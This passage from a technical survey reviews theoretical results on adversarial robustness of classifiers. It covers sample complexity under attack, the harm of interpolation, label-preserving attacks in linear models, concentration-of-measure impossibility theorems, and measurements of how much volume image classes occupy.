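Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, studied what happens when n is large compared with d. They allow any shared covariance and an attacker limited by any norm, and they measure how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible one. That lowest error is Φ(−r/2), where r is the distance between the class means, in standard deviations of the noise, after the attacker has moved them as close together as the budget allows. The best excess error that any method can guarantee is of order

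e^(−r²/8) · d/n,

up to smaller factors in r. Dan and colleagues prove the lower bound by showing that the robust problem is at least as hard as ordinary classification with the means already moved.

Dan and colleagues' method estimates the means and the covariance, uses them to compute the attacker's best shift, and builds the robust rule for the shifted means. Averaging alone does not always converge to the lowest robust error, because its weights converge to μ as the data grow, and μ can differ from the robust weights. In a 50-dimensional simulation, the averaging rule's excess error leveled off above zero, while that of Dan and colleagues' method kept shrinking.

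The excess error scales as d/n with or without an attacker, but an attacker reduces r, which increases the factor multiplying d/n. For spherical noise with σ = 1, class centres at distance 3 from the boundary and an ℓ2 budget of 1, the ratio of the factor with an attacker to the factor without one is e^2.5, so reaching the same excess error under attack takes about 12 times as many examples. This ratio stays bounded if the budget is at most of order 1/‖μ‖, but it can grow exponentially with d for widely separated classes and large budgets.

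With more training data, adversarially trained classifiers can also fall further behind ordinary ones in standard accuracy. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this for both the Gaussian and the Bernoulli model in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that the standard accuracy of adversarially trained models can itself rise or fall as data are added. It can fall when a classifier learns more precisely to ignore faint coordinates.

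### Fitting the training data exactly

Large networks often interpolate, meaning that they fit every training example exactly or almost exactly. Interpolation can be harmless for ordinary error, but Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that it is harmful under attack when the training outputs contain noise. In regression, where the output is a number, an interpolating rule reproduces the noise at each training input. A new input rarely coincides with a training input, but an attacker with budget ε can move it to a nearby one, where the prediction contains that noise.

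If the density of the inputs is bounded above and below on a d-dimensional cube, the number of training inputs within attack range ε of a given input is of order nε^d. While this number is small, interpolation adds a term of the same order to the squared error under attack. Once the number reaches about 1, the error no longer converges to zero, and beyond that the error grows like log(nε^d), so more data make an interpolating rule worse. In a one-dimensional simulation with an attack budget of 0.1, raising n from 80 to 300 increased the error under attack from 1.23 to 2.25 for an interpolating method and reduced it from 0.19 to 0.12 for a smooth method that did not interpolate.

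Peng and Yang's lower bound applies to every network architecture, but it probably explains little about photographs. The cube gets harder to fill with training points as d grows. With 50,000 training images spread evenly over the cube at d = 3,072, an ℓ∞ attacker would have to change each value by about half its range to reach even one of them. Real images occupy a much smaller region, so the required change could differ, but most of their labels also contain little noise.

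Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, found a different mechanism that needs no noise. They studied linear regression in which true weights of length 1 determine the output exactly, and the attacker may move inputs only perpendicular to those weights, so the true output stays the same. Let n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, with more coordinates than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest. Let a be the length of its error along the true weights, b the length of its perpendicular part, and R = a² + b² its ordinary squared error. The squared error under attack is

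R + ε²b² + εb√(8R/π).

With five times as many coordinates as examples, a² = 0.64 and b² = 0.16, so the error R is 0.80. An attack of length 0.4, tiny compared with an input of length √d, raises the error to 1.05. This is worse than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1.00 that no attack can change.

A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, improves robustness here. It increases the error along the true direction but reduces the perpendicular part faster, and the attacker can exploit only the perpendicular part. Without an attacker, the best penalty in this noiseless problem is zero. Donhauser and colleagues obtained similar results for adversarially trained logistic regression, and neural networks that separated the digits 1 and 3 were also more robust when training was stopped early.

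Adversarial training can itself supply such a penalty. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derived equations that predict the learning curve of adversarial training on two Gaussian classes when each step uses one new example and d is large. For squared loss and a single Gaussian class, the error evolves, up to constant factors, like that of ordinary training with an adaptive ridge penalty and learning rate. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani earlier derived the exact relation between standard and robust error after adversarial training for linear regression. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, notes that the curve relating the two errors approaches a limit that applies to every estimator as n/d increases.

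### Does the attack change the true label?

When a rule is learned from limited data, an attack on the shift model can change the rule's answer without changing which class is more likely. The objection that the attack makes the other class more likely, and the new answer therefore correct, is then much weaker. In the 10,000-coordinate example with one training example, changing every coordinate by 0.25 in the direction that hurts the learned rule most reduces the learned score by about 12,100, from an average of 10,000 to below zero. The same perturbation reduces the true score θ·x by only about 330 out of 10,000, because the learned weights are mostly error, so the original class remains practically certain.

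Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro removed the remaining change altogether in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. They assume that a true score determines the class probabilities at every point. A "consistent" attack, or label-preserving attack, changes the model's answer while leaving the true score exactly the same. They compare the ordinary robust error with two new measures:

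- The consistent robust error counts inputs that are wrong already or that a label-preserving attack can make wrong.
- The consistent boundary error counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly until a label-preserving attack makes them wrong.

Requiring the true score to stay exactly the same is stricter than necessary. If the true class is the sign of the score, an attack could change the score from 5 to 4 without changing the label. The two consistent measures are therefore lower bounds on the harm that label-preserving attacks can do, and the ordinary robust error is an upper bound.

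### When a label-preserving attack exists

For linear rules, the condition takes only a few steps to derive. Let w be the true weights and ŵ the learned ones. An attack δ leaves the true score unchanged if w·δ = 0, so δ has to be perpendicular to w. Split ŵ into a part along w and a perpendicular part ŵ⊥. The attack cannot affect the part along w, so it changes the learned score by ŵ⊥·δ. With an ℓ2 budget ε, this change is largest when δ points along ŵ⊥, or directly against it, and has length ε. Both directions are allowed because ŵ⊥ is perpendicular to w. The attack can therefore reach or cross the learned boundary exactly when

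ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|.

This holds for any input distribution. If m is the correlation (the cosine of the angle) between ŵ and w, then ‖ŵ⊥‖ = √(1 − m²) · ‖ŵ‖, so a label-preserving attack has to be 1/√(1 − m²) times as long as an unrestricted one. At m = 0.9 the factor is 2.3, and at m = 1 no label-preserving attack exists.

To find how many inputs are vulnerable, Vilucchio and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs. If each coordinate has variance 1/d, an input has length about 1 and its learned score has standard deviation ‖ŵ‖/√d. The share of inputs with a label-preserving attack is then

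2Φ(ε√d · √(1 − m²)) − 1.

The table uses m = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, which is about 5% of an input's length. If the true class is the sign of w·x, the learned rule has a standard error of 14.4% at both dimensions.

| Share of inputs | d = 100 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| A label-preserving attack can change the answer | 17.3% | 77.3% |
| Consistent boundary error | 10.1% | 63.0% |
| Consistent robust error | 24.5% | 77.3% |
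| Robust error | 40.6% | 99.4% |

The top row exceeds the boundary error because it includes inputs that the rule already misclassifies and that an attack would correct.

Small estimation errors in many irrelevant directions are therefore enough to produce adversarial examples, even when the labels are unambiguous. If the perpendicular part of ŵ is spread evenly over the other 3,071 directions, each component is only about 0.8% of the length of ŵ. The contributions of these components mostly cancel on an ordinary input, but the attack makes them add up. A more accurate rule is also vulnerable if the dimension is high enough. At m = 0.99, the standard error is 4.5%. A label-preserving attack of length 0.05 then exists for 30% of inputs at d = 3,072 and for 99% at d = 150,528, the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

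These percentages depend on an unrealistic feature of the data. The Gaussian inputs form a single cloud, and the true boundary passes through its middle, so at d = 3,072 half of all inputs lie within 0.012 of the boundary. Photographs of different classes are much further apart. But the condition also applies to the shift model, whose classes can be well separated. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, σ = 1 and ‖θ‖ = 3, if θ is estimated by averaging, the shortest label-preserving attack from a class centre typically has length ‖θ‖²√n / (σ√d), or 0.09√n.

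| Training examples | Standard error | Shortest attack from a class centre | Shortest label-preserving attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.33% | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.14% | 3.0 | 28 |

Inputs have a length of about 100. The rule learned from 5,000 examples is 99.67% accurate, but changing an input by about 6% of its length can still fool it without changing the true odds. As the training data grow, label-preserving attacks must become larger and larger, while the length of the unrestricted attack approaches 3, its fixed length against the true rule.

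### What a better estimator could remove

Vilucchio and colleagues divide the misalignment between ŵ and w into an algorithmic gap and a statistical gap. The algorithmic gap is how much worse a given method does than the best possible estimator, and better training can reduce it. The statistical gap is the misalignment that remains for the best estimator with the same data. If the true weights can take any values in a continuous range, the statistical gap shrinks as n/d grows but never reaches zero at a finite ratio. If the true weights are sparse or come from a discrete set, enough data can allow exact recovery, which leaves no label-preserving attack.

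The split matters for deep networks because more data help only if the algorithm uses them. Richardson and Weiss's network stayed fragile even with a million training images, although a much more robust rule existed, which suggests a large algorithmic gap.

Vilucchio and colleagues calculate the errors of robustly trained linear rules on Gaussian data exactly, in the limit where the number of training samples n and the dimension d grow at a fixed ratio. All three errors fall as n/d rises, and the consistent robust error falls faster than the ordinary robust error. Simulations with d = 500 already agree well with the formulas.

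They also examine overparameterization, which means using more parameters than the data require. In their model, d hidden numbers determine the label, the learner sees p noisy features of them, and the attacker perturbs the hidden numbers. Over a moderate range of p/n, adding features slightly increases the robust error and the consistent boundary error but reduces the consistent robust error. The larger model gets more unaltered inputs right, but attacks can overturn more of its correct answers. In the limit of extremely many features, the trends in the two consistent measures reverse. Whether adding features makes a model more robust therefore depends on the measure and on how many features the model already has.

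A two-layer neural network trained on the same artificial data showed the moderate-range pattern as p rose from 1,000 to 16,000. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, the consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. Vilucchio and colleagues had to generate the labels for these images from a known linear rule on random features, because the true score of a real image is unknown. The exact theory also treats the features as fixed, whereas deep networks learn theirs during training.

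## Concentration of measure: why a small error region lies near most inputs

An attack on a rule learned from limited data exploits the errors in that rule's weights. Several theorems from 2018 and 2019 reach a similar conclusion for every classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies close to any set of moderate probability. If the inputs a classifier gets wrong have moderate probability, nearly every input is close to one of them.

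### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Suppose the inputs of one class are Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each of d independent coordinates. Let E be the error region, the set of points where the classifier gives this class a wrong label, and let p be its probability. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can reach E from any point within distance ε of it. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s, the share of inputs in this enlarged region is at least

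Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33. A budget of 2.33σ therefore raises the expression to Φ(0), so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error. Measured from the class centre, a typical input has length σ√d, which is 388σ for a photograph with 150,528 values.

The inequality is an equality when E is a half-space, which is all points on one side of a flat boundary. If E consists of the points whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33σ, the inputs within 2.33σ of E are those with a positive first coordinate, or half of all inputs. Any other region of the same probability grows at least as fast when enlarged. In the shift model, for example, the best rule has a flat boundary 3σ from each class centre and an error rate of 0.13%. No other rule with that error rate leaves half of a class further than 3σ from its errors.

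| Error rate | At least half of inputs within | At least 99% of inputs within | Distance for half, as a share of input length, d = 3,072 | The same, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 4.65σ | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 7.08σ | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 8.32σ | 10.8% | 1.5% |

These distances grow very slowly as accuracy improves. At d = 150,528, a classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for half of its inputs to be more than a tenth of their length from the nearest error.

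### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on data for which a perfect classifier exists. The two classes are spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

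Their attack takes small steps that raise the network's loss and rescales the input to its original length after each step, so the altered input stays on its sphere and keeps its true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem uses the isoperimetric inequality for a sphere. Among error regions of a given probability, a cap (the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut) lies furthest from the other points on average. On a sphere of radius 1, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever way the cap faces. The average distance to an error is therefore at most about

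−Φ⁻¹(p) / √d.

With d = 500 and an error rate of one in ten million, this is 0.23, compared with the measured 0.18. A distance of 0.3 would require an error rate of at most about one in 100 billion. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. Whenever errors were frequent enough to measure, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum.

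The spheres are 0.3 apart, so even a perfect classifier must change its answer within 0.3 of every point on the inner sphere. The distance of 0.18 is notable because the point at that distance is a possible input that the classifier gets wrong, rather than a point between the classes.

A simpler network shows how errors can be very rare and still lie close to most inputs. It rotates the input to z and answers "inner sphere" when the sum of αᵢzᵢ² over the 500 coordinates is below 1. It classifies every point correctly exactly when all the coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. When each training step used fresh examples, the network learned coefficients in this range and had no adversarial examples on the spheres. When Gilmer and colleagues limited it to a million training examples, more than half of the coefficients ended up outside the range, but it still made no errors on 20 million test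 points. The errors in the coefficients mostly cancel on a random input, but an attacker can move the input towards directions whose coefficients are too large.

The theorem doesn't explain why a network's error rate stays above zero. Gilmer and colleagues also trained this simpler network starting from a perfect solution. Its average loss on test data kept falling, but after 1,000 steps adversarial examples had reappeared. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, which can fall while the network starts to misclassify a few rare inputs.

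### Bounded densities on the cube

Images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so they lie in a cube rather than on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, assume that a class has a density of at most U on this cube, where a density of 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. They also assume that the classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the cube, which holds for every class except possibly one. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the share of the class that the classifier gets wrong already or that an attacker can make it get wrong is then at least

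1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(Their simplified formula has 2π in the exponent, but the inequality from which they derive it gives π.)

The proof transfers the Gaussian result to the cube. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector gives a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5, and points within 2.5ε of each other in the Gaussian space end up within ε of each other in the cube. The points with other labels fill at least half of the cube. At most 0.7% of the cube is farther than ε = 1 from these points, and this remainder contains all the safe inputs. A class with density at most U therefore has at most 0.7% × U of its probability there.

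With U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is therefore either misclassified or within distance 1 of a point that the classifier labels differently. That distance is small compared with the length of a uniformly random point, which is about 32 at d = 3,072 and 224 at d = 150,528. But U = 1 is an extreme case, because the class is then spread evenly over the whole cube. A classifier that assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube misclassifies at least half of the class even without any perturbation.

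With U = 2, the bound is 98.6%, even if the classifier is perfect. For example, one class could fill the half of the cube where the first pixel is below 0.5, and the other class could fill the rest. Every input is then within 0.5 of the other class, so the attack can change an input of one class into an input of the other. Under the theorem, an attack succeeds whenever the classifier's output differs from the original label, whether or not the true class has changed.

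The density bound is a strong assumption. If a class uses only half of the range of each pixel, U is at least 2^d. At d = 3,072, the theorem then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, almost half of the cube's diagonal. For the same reason, it gives no guarantee at small ε for localized distributions, which put nearly all their probability in an exponentially small volume.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. For ℓ∞ attacks, the theorem gives almost no guarantee at realistic budgets. No proof could do much better, because a classifier that only checks whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5 has just 3.1% of the cube within 8/255 of its boundary on each side. The guarantee is strong if the attacker can change a limited number of pixel values by any amount. At d = 3,072 and U = 2, changing 150 values is enough to cause an error on at least 99.7% of the class.

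### Other concentrated distributions

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument needs no exact isoperimetric inequality. They define a concentration function α(b) as the largest possible probability that an input lies further than b from a set of probability at least ½. They prove that if the error rate is greater than α(b₁), an attacker with budget b₁ can turn more than half of all inputs into errors, and an additional budget b₂ leaves at most a fraction α(b₂) of all inputs safe.

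If the error rate exceeds α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, at least half would be further than b₁ from every error, and concentration would limit the error rate to at most α(b₁). Applying concentration again, this time to the set of inputs within b₁ of an error, gives the second part of the result.

In a normal Lévy family, α(b) is at most k₁·e^(−k₂b²d) for constants k₁ and k₂, with distances scaled so that inputs have a length of about 1. An attack then needs a length of order 1/√d, up to a logarithmic factor in the error rate. Normal Lévy families include spheres, Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on cubes and balls.

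Concentration of measure also occurs for inputs with independent coordinates, whatever the distribution of each, when distance is the number of coordinates changed. With 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, an attacker allowed to change up to 304 of them can cause errors on at least 99% of inputs. Diochnos and colleagues' earlier result for random bits is a special case.

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) covers many of the same cases with a transport inequality. Under this inequality, turning the data distribution into another one requires moving probability a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2K), where K is the relative entropy, a measure of how much the new distribution differs from the original.

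To apply this, compare the errors, which have probability p, with the inputs further than ε from every error, which have probability q. Restricting the data to the errors gives a relative entropy of ln(1/p), and restricting them to the safe inputs gives ln(1/q). These two restricted distributions are at least ε apart, so

ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/p)) + σ√(2 ln(1/q)).

Once ε exceeds the first term, q must shrink rapidly as ε grows. With an error rate of 1%, the first term is 3.03σ, and at most 1% of inputs are safe when ε is twice that, about 6.1σ. The exact Gaussian result gives the same 1% limit at 4.65σ, so Dohmatob's theorem applies more widely but gives a looser bound.

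The theorem applies to each class separately. It covers spheres, Gaussian classes with unequal variances (where σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction), and smooth transformations of these distributions. Dohmatob also states an ℓ∞ version in which the required budget falls by a factor of √d, but this reduction can't hold for every classifier. If the errors are the points whose first coordinate exceeds some value, changing the other coordinates doesn't help the attacker. The factor is correct when the boundary depends equally on all coordinates, as in the shift model with equal shifts.

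### Images from a smooth generator

All of these theorems except the one for the cube require errors. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, need only a change of prediction, so their result also covers perfect classifiers. They assume that a generator g turns k independent standard Gaussian numbers z into an image g(z). The generator is smooth, in the sense that moving z by a distance r moves the image by at most Lr. If no predicted class covers more than half of the images, the share of images for which a perturbation of length η can change the prediction is at least

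1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. Suppose the images are scaled to have the same average length as z, about √k. With L = 1, an attack of length 2 is then 20% of the average image length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000.

The proof applies the Gaussian inequality to z. For each class, the values of z that lead to a different prediction have a total probability of at least ½, so most values of z are close to one of these. The generator maps nearby values of z to nearby images. The attack gets easier with more classes. At η = L, the general form of the theorem guarantees success for 68% of images with two equally common classes, 89% with ten and 98% with a thousand.

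The bound is exact for two equal classes if the boundary is flat in the space of z and a change of size r in z moves the image by the full distance Lr. Fawzi and colleagues contrast this with two classes arranged like a checkerboard with squares of side 1. With k = 100, a change of 0.05 in z can change the class of at least 99.4% of inputs, compared with 4% for a flat boundary.

They also proved that adversarial perturbations can transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images and no predicted class is too common, then for at least the share of images given above, minus 2δ, a single perturbation can fool both. With 5% disagreement and η = 2L, that is at least 73% of images.

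The altered image is also a possible output of the generator, and it may really belong to the new class. The theorem holds for any way of dividing the images into classes, including the way people do it. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if human vision withstands all small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

The bound also allows for much more robust networks. With a 100-dimensional generator fitted to CIFAR-10, it implies that a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's length changes the prediction for a quarter of images. The corresponding measured size was about 0.02% for ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one.

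### Where the guarantees stop

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Needs a non-zero error rate? | Size of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere of radius 1 | Yes | Order 1/√d |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density at most U on the cube | No | About 1 for small U, where a uniformly random input has length √(d/3) |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Normal Lévy family, inputs of length about 1 | Yes | Order 1/√d |
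| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with k latent numbers | No | About 2L, where inputs have length √k |
| Dohmatob | Transport inequality with constant σ | Yes | A few σ |

As in the shift model, these attacks are small only relative to the input. They become relatively smaller as d grows only if the extra coordinates add variation of their own. Enlarging an image adds no such variation, and in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with a linear classifier, the change needed per pixel stayed about the same. Shafahi and colleagues prove a version of this for all classifiers. If each pixel of an MNIST image becomes a b × b block of identical pixels, the length of the images and the perturbation length at which every classifier is vulnerable both grow by a factor of b.

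Unequal variances also weaken the guarantees. Suppose a class is Gaussian with 150,528 coordinates and a single direction holds 5% of the total variance. The standard deviation in that direction is then 22% of a typical input's length. If a classifier has a 1% error rate and its errors all lie at the far end of that direction, half of the inputs are at least 52% of a typical input's length from an error. With equal variances, the figure is 0.6%. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region of this kind for MNIST. It contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the region was 6.59, compared with 1.3 for the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate.

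### Why random noise misses nearby errors

As in the shift model, random noise rarely reaches errors even though they lie close to most inputs. Fawzi and Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, gave an early theoretical account of this difference between random and adversarial perturbations for simple classifiers. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the relationship between the two to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise.

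Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance D from an image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value. However many pixels there are, the noise moves the image towards or away from the boundary by an amount with standard deviation s. The share μ of noisy copies that cross the boundary is therefore Φ(−D/s), which gives

D = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If the noise has standard deviation s = 0.1 in each coordinate and 1% of the noisy copies are errors, the nearest error is 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a length of about 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest error. If the noise were scaled down to a typical length of 0.23, it would cross the boundary with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

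Ford and colleagues compared this formula with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. Individual images can also deviate a lot. For one panda photograph, the formula used the rate at which noise produced the label "miniature poodle" to predict an error at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

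They also applied the isoperimetric inequality to noisy copies of a single image. The copies are exactly Gaussian, so the inequality holds without assumptions about natural images. If a share μ of the copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within −s·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The five networks they tested were already close to this limit, so moving errors further from the noisy images would require lowering the error rate under noise. However, the inequality does not guarantee that an error lies near the original image.

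In Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, noise changed the predicted class more often than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would produce, possibly because the attack had not found the nearest error. If the nearest error was modestly closer, that could account for much of the discrepancy. For example, if noise ten times as long as the attack changes an image's class about once in 2,000 draws, a flat boundary at roughly 0.6 times the attack's distance would explain the rate.

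The contrast between noise and attacks also depends on a gap between the inputs and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show this with a ball of radius 1 cut into two halves, one for each class. When the dimension d is high, nearly all inputs lie within a few multiples of 1/√d of the cut, and random noise moves them toward or away from it by distances on the same scale. Noise of length 0.1 therefore changes the class of about 3% of inputs, however large d is. If the two halves are a fixed distance apart, this share falls exponentially with d.

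*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) analyses an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, an intermediate case between random noise and an unrestricted attack. For a flat boundary, the best unit vector in the subspace typically has a component of about √(k/d) along the most effective direction, so the attack has to be about √(d/k) times as long as an unrestricted one. With 10,000 standard Gaussian coordinates and a boundary through the centre, an unrestricted attack of length 1 changes the answer for 68% of inputs. An attack restricted to a random 100-dimensional subspace needs a length of about 10 to do the same, which is still only a tenth of the length of a typical input.

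This helps explain why attackers can succeed without access to a network's gradient. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, an attack that repeatedly queries the network. On ImageNet photographs, it succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000. For a flat boundary, restricting the attack to that many random directions makes the change needed to cross the boundary only about 9.5 times as long.

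## Whether natural images meet the concentration assumptions

The concentration theorems apply to photographs only if photographs are spread over the space of possible images as the theorems assume. Researchers have tested this by estimating how much volume a class of images occupies, and by searching real datasets for a set of errors that few images are near.

### Small volumes and robust classifiers

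Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has a localized distribution. Scale the inputs so that they lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its surface. Suppose a classifier has a robust error of at most δ at an ℓ2 budget of ε. Then some class puts at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region with a volume of at most

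C · e^(−εd),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier labels as that class.

For the proof, note that the robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a robust error of at most δ. Let A be the region with that class's label. An input is safe only if everything within ε of it also lies in A, so at least 1 − δ of the class lies in the core of A, at least ε from its edge. Adding a ball of radius ε around every point of the core gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result about the volumes of such sums, then gives

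vol(core)^(1/d) + ε · vol(unit ball)^(1/d) ≤ vol(A)^(1/d).

Since A lies inside the unit ball, the core has at most (1 − ε)^d of A's volume, which is less than e^(−εd).

With ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072, the core has at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of A. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because reducing a ball's radius by 1% in 3,072 dimensions shrinks its volume by the same factor. The images of a class can therefore occupy an exponentially small volume and still differ a lot from each other.

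Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since all the classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class k has a region S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. A classifier that assigns class k to points within ε of S_k but not within ε of any other region then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. If an input in S_k is more than 2ε from every other region, a perturbation of length ε or less leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so the classifier still classifies it correctly. The proof does not use the regions' volumes. The robustness comes from the separation between classes, as it does with Yang and colleagues' rule of choosing the class of the nearest image.

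Pal and colleagues use a sphere of radius 1 to show how such data escape the earlier impossibility results. Class 1 lies within an angle of 0.1 of a fixed point P. Its density rises so steeply towards P that the angle from P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. Shafahi and colleagues had proved a counterpart of their cube bound for the sphere, in which the share of a class that is misclassified or open to attack is at least

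1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(d−1)ε²/2),

where V is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform one. In this example V is infinite for class 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A flat boundary between the two classes labels every input correctly. When d is large, perturbations of length up to 0.01 can fool it on 10% of class 1 and almost none of class 2, so its robust error is about 5%. If perturbations can be as long as 0.1, all of class 1 is vulnerable, because the classes touch. Pal and colleagues also consider a version in which class 2 clusters within an angle of π/2 of the opposite pole. The classes are then 1.47 apart, and a flat boundary midway between them withstands every perturbation shorter than 0.73.

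### The volume of image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localization in three datasets: 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 15,000 photographs of 30 foods, and 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. They shrank high-resolution originals to several sizes, which changes the number of pixel values but largely preserves the content.

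To estimate the volume of a class, they found the principal directions of its images and enclosed the images in a box aligned with those directions. They then calculated the localization rate

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d.

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ), while the cube of all possible images has sides of length 1.

| Dataset | Average class, 32 × 32 | Average class, 96 × 96 | Whole dataset, 32 × 32 | Whole dataset, 96 × 96 |
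|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Foods | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| Image generators | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For an average class of seeds, the mean side length falls from 0.45 to 0.05. The volume would shrink exponentially with d even if λ were constant, and it shrinks faster here because λ rises.

With these values, the cube bound gives no guarantee for realistic attacks. A class inside such a box has a highest density U of at least e^(λd). Let γ = ε²/d be the mean squared change per pixel value. The factor U · e^(−πε²) in the bound is then at least e^(d(λ − πγ)), which is very large unless γ exceeds about λ/π. For the seeds, this threshold is 0.25 at 32 × 32, equivalent to changing every value by about half its range, and 0.93 at 96 × 96, equivalent to nearly the full range. The attacks that defeat trained networks have a γ below 0.001.

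Most of the localization is common to all the classes. At 96 × 96, all the seed photographs together have a rate of 2.31, compared with 2.91 for an average class, probably because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal in photographs of any kind. Enlarging the images by duplicating their pixels would make the volume exactly zero without making the classes any easier to tell apart. A high λ therefore shows that the necessary condition holds, but not that the classes are separated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation condition generally intractable to check for real images.

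### How far to trust the boxes

A 96 × 96 image has 27,648 values, and the box has zero volume unless the class has more images than that. Some classes have only 300, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used flips, rotations, crops, filters and JPEG compression to generate at least 30,000 images per class, including 100 versions of each seed photograph. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution. The shortest sides of the box may mostly reflect how far these edits move an image, rather than how much the seed photographs differ.

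The box contains all of the class's images only because it was fitted to them. Even if the 30,000 images were independent, the directions were fixed in advance and the coordinates were independent, a new image would fall outside at least one of the 27,648 ranges about 84% of the time. Fitting the directions to the same images shortens the box further. For independent Gaussian data, this would raise λ by about 0.03 at 32 × 32 and 0.39 at 96 × 96, which is about a sixth of the measured rise for seeds. The effect could be larger with 100 versions of each photograph. However, a box includes a lot of empty space in its corners, so the region that a class occupies may be much smaller.

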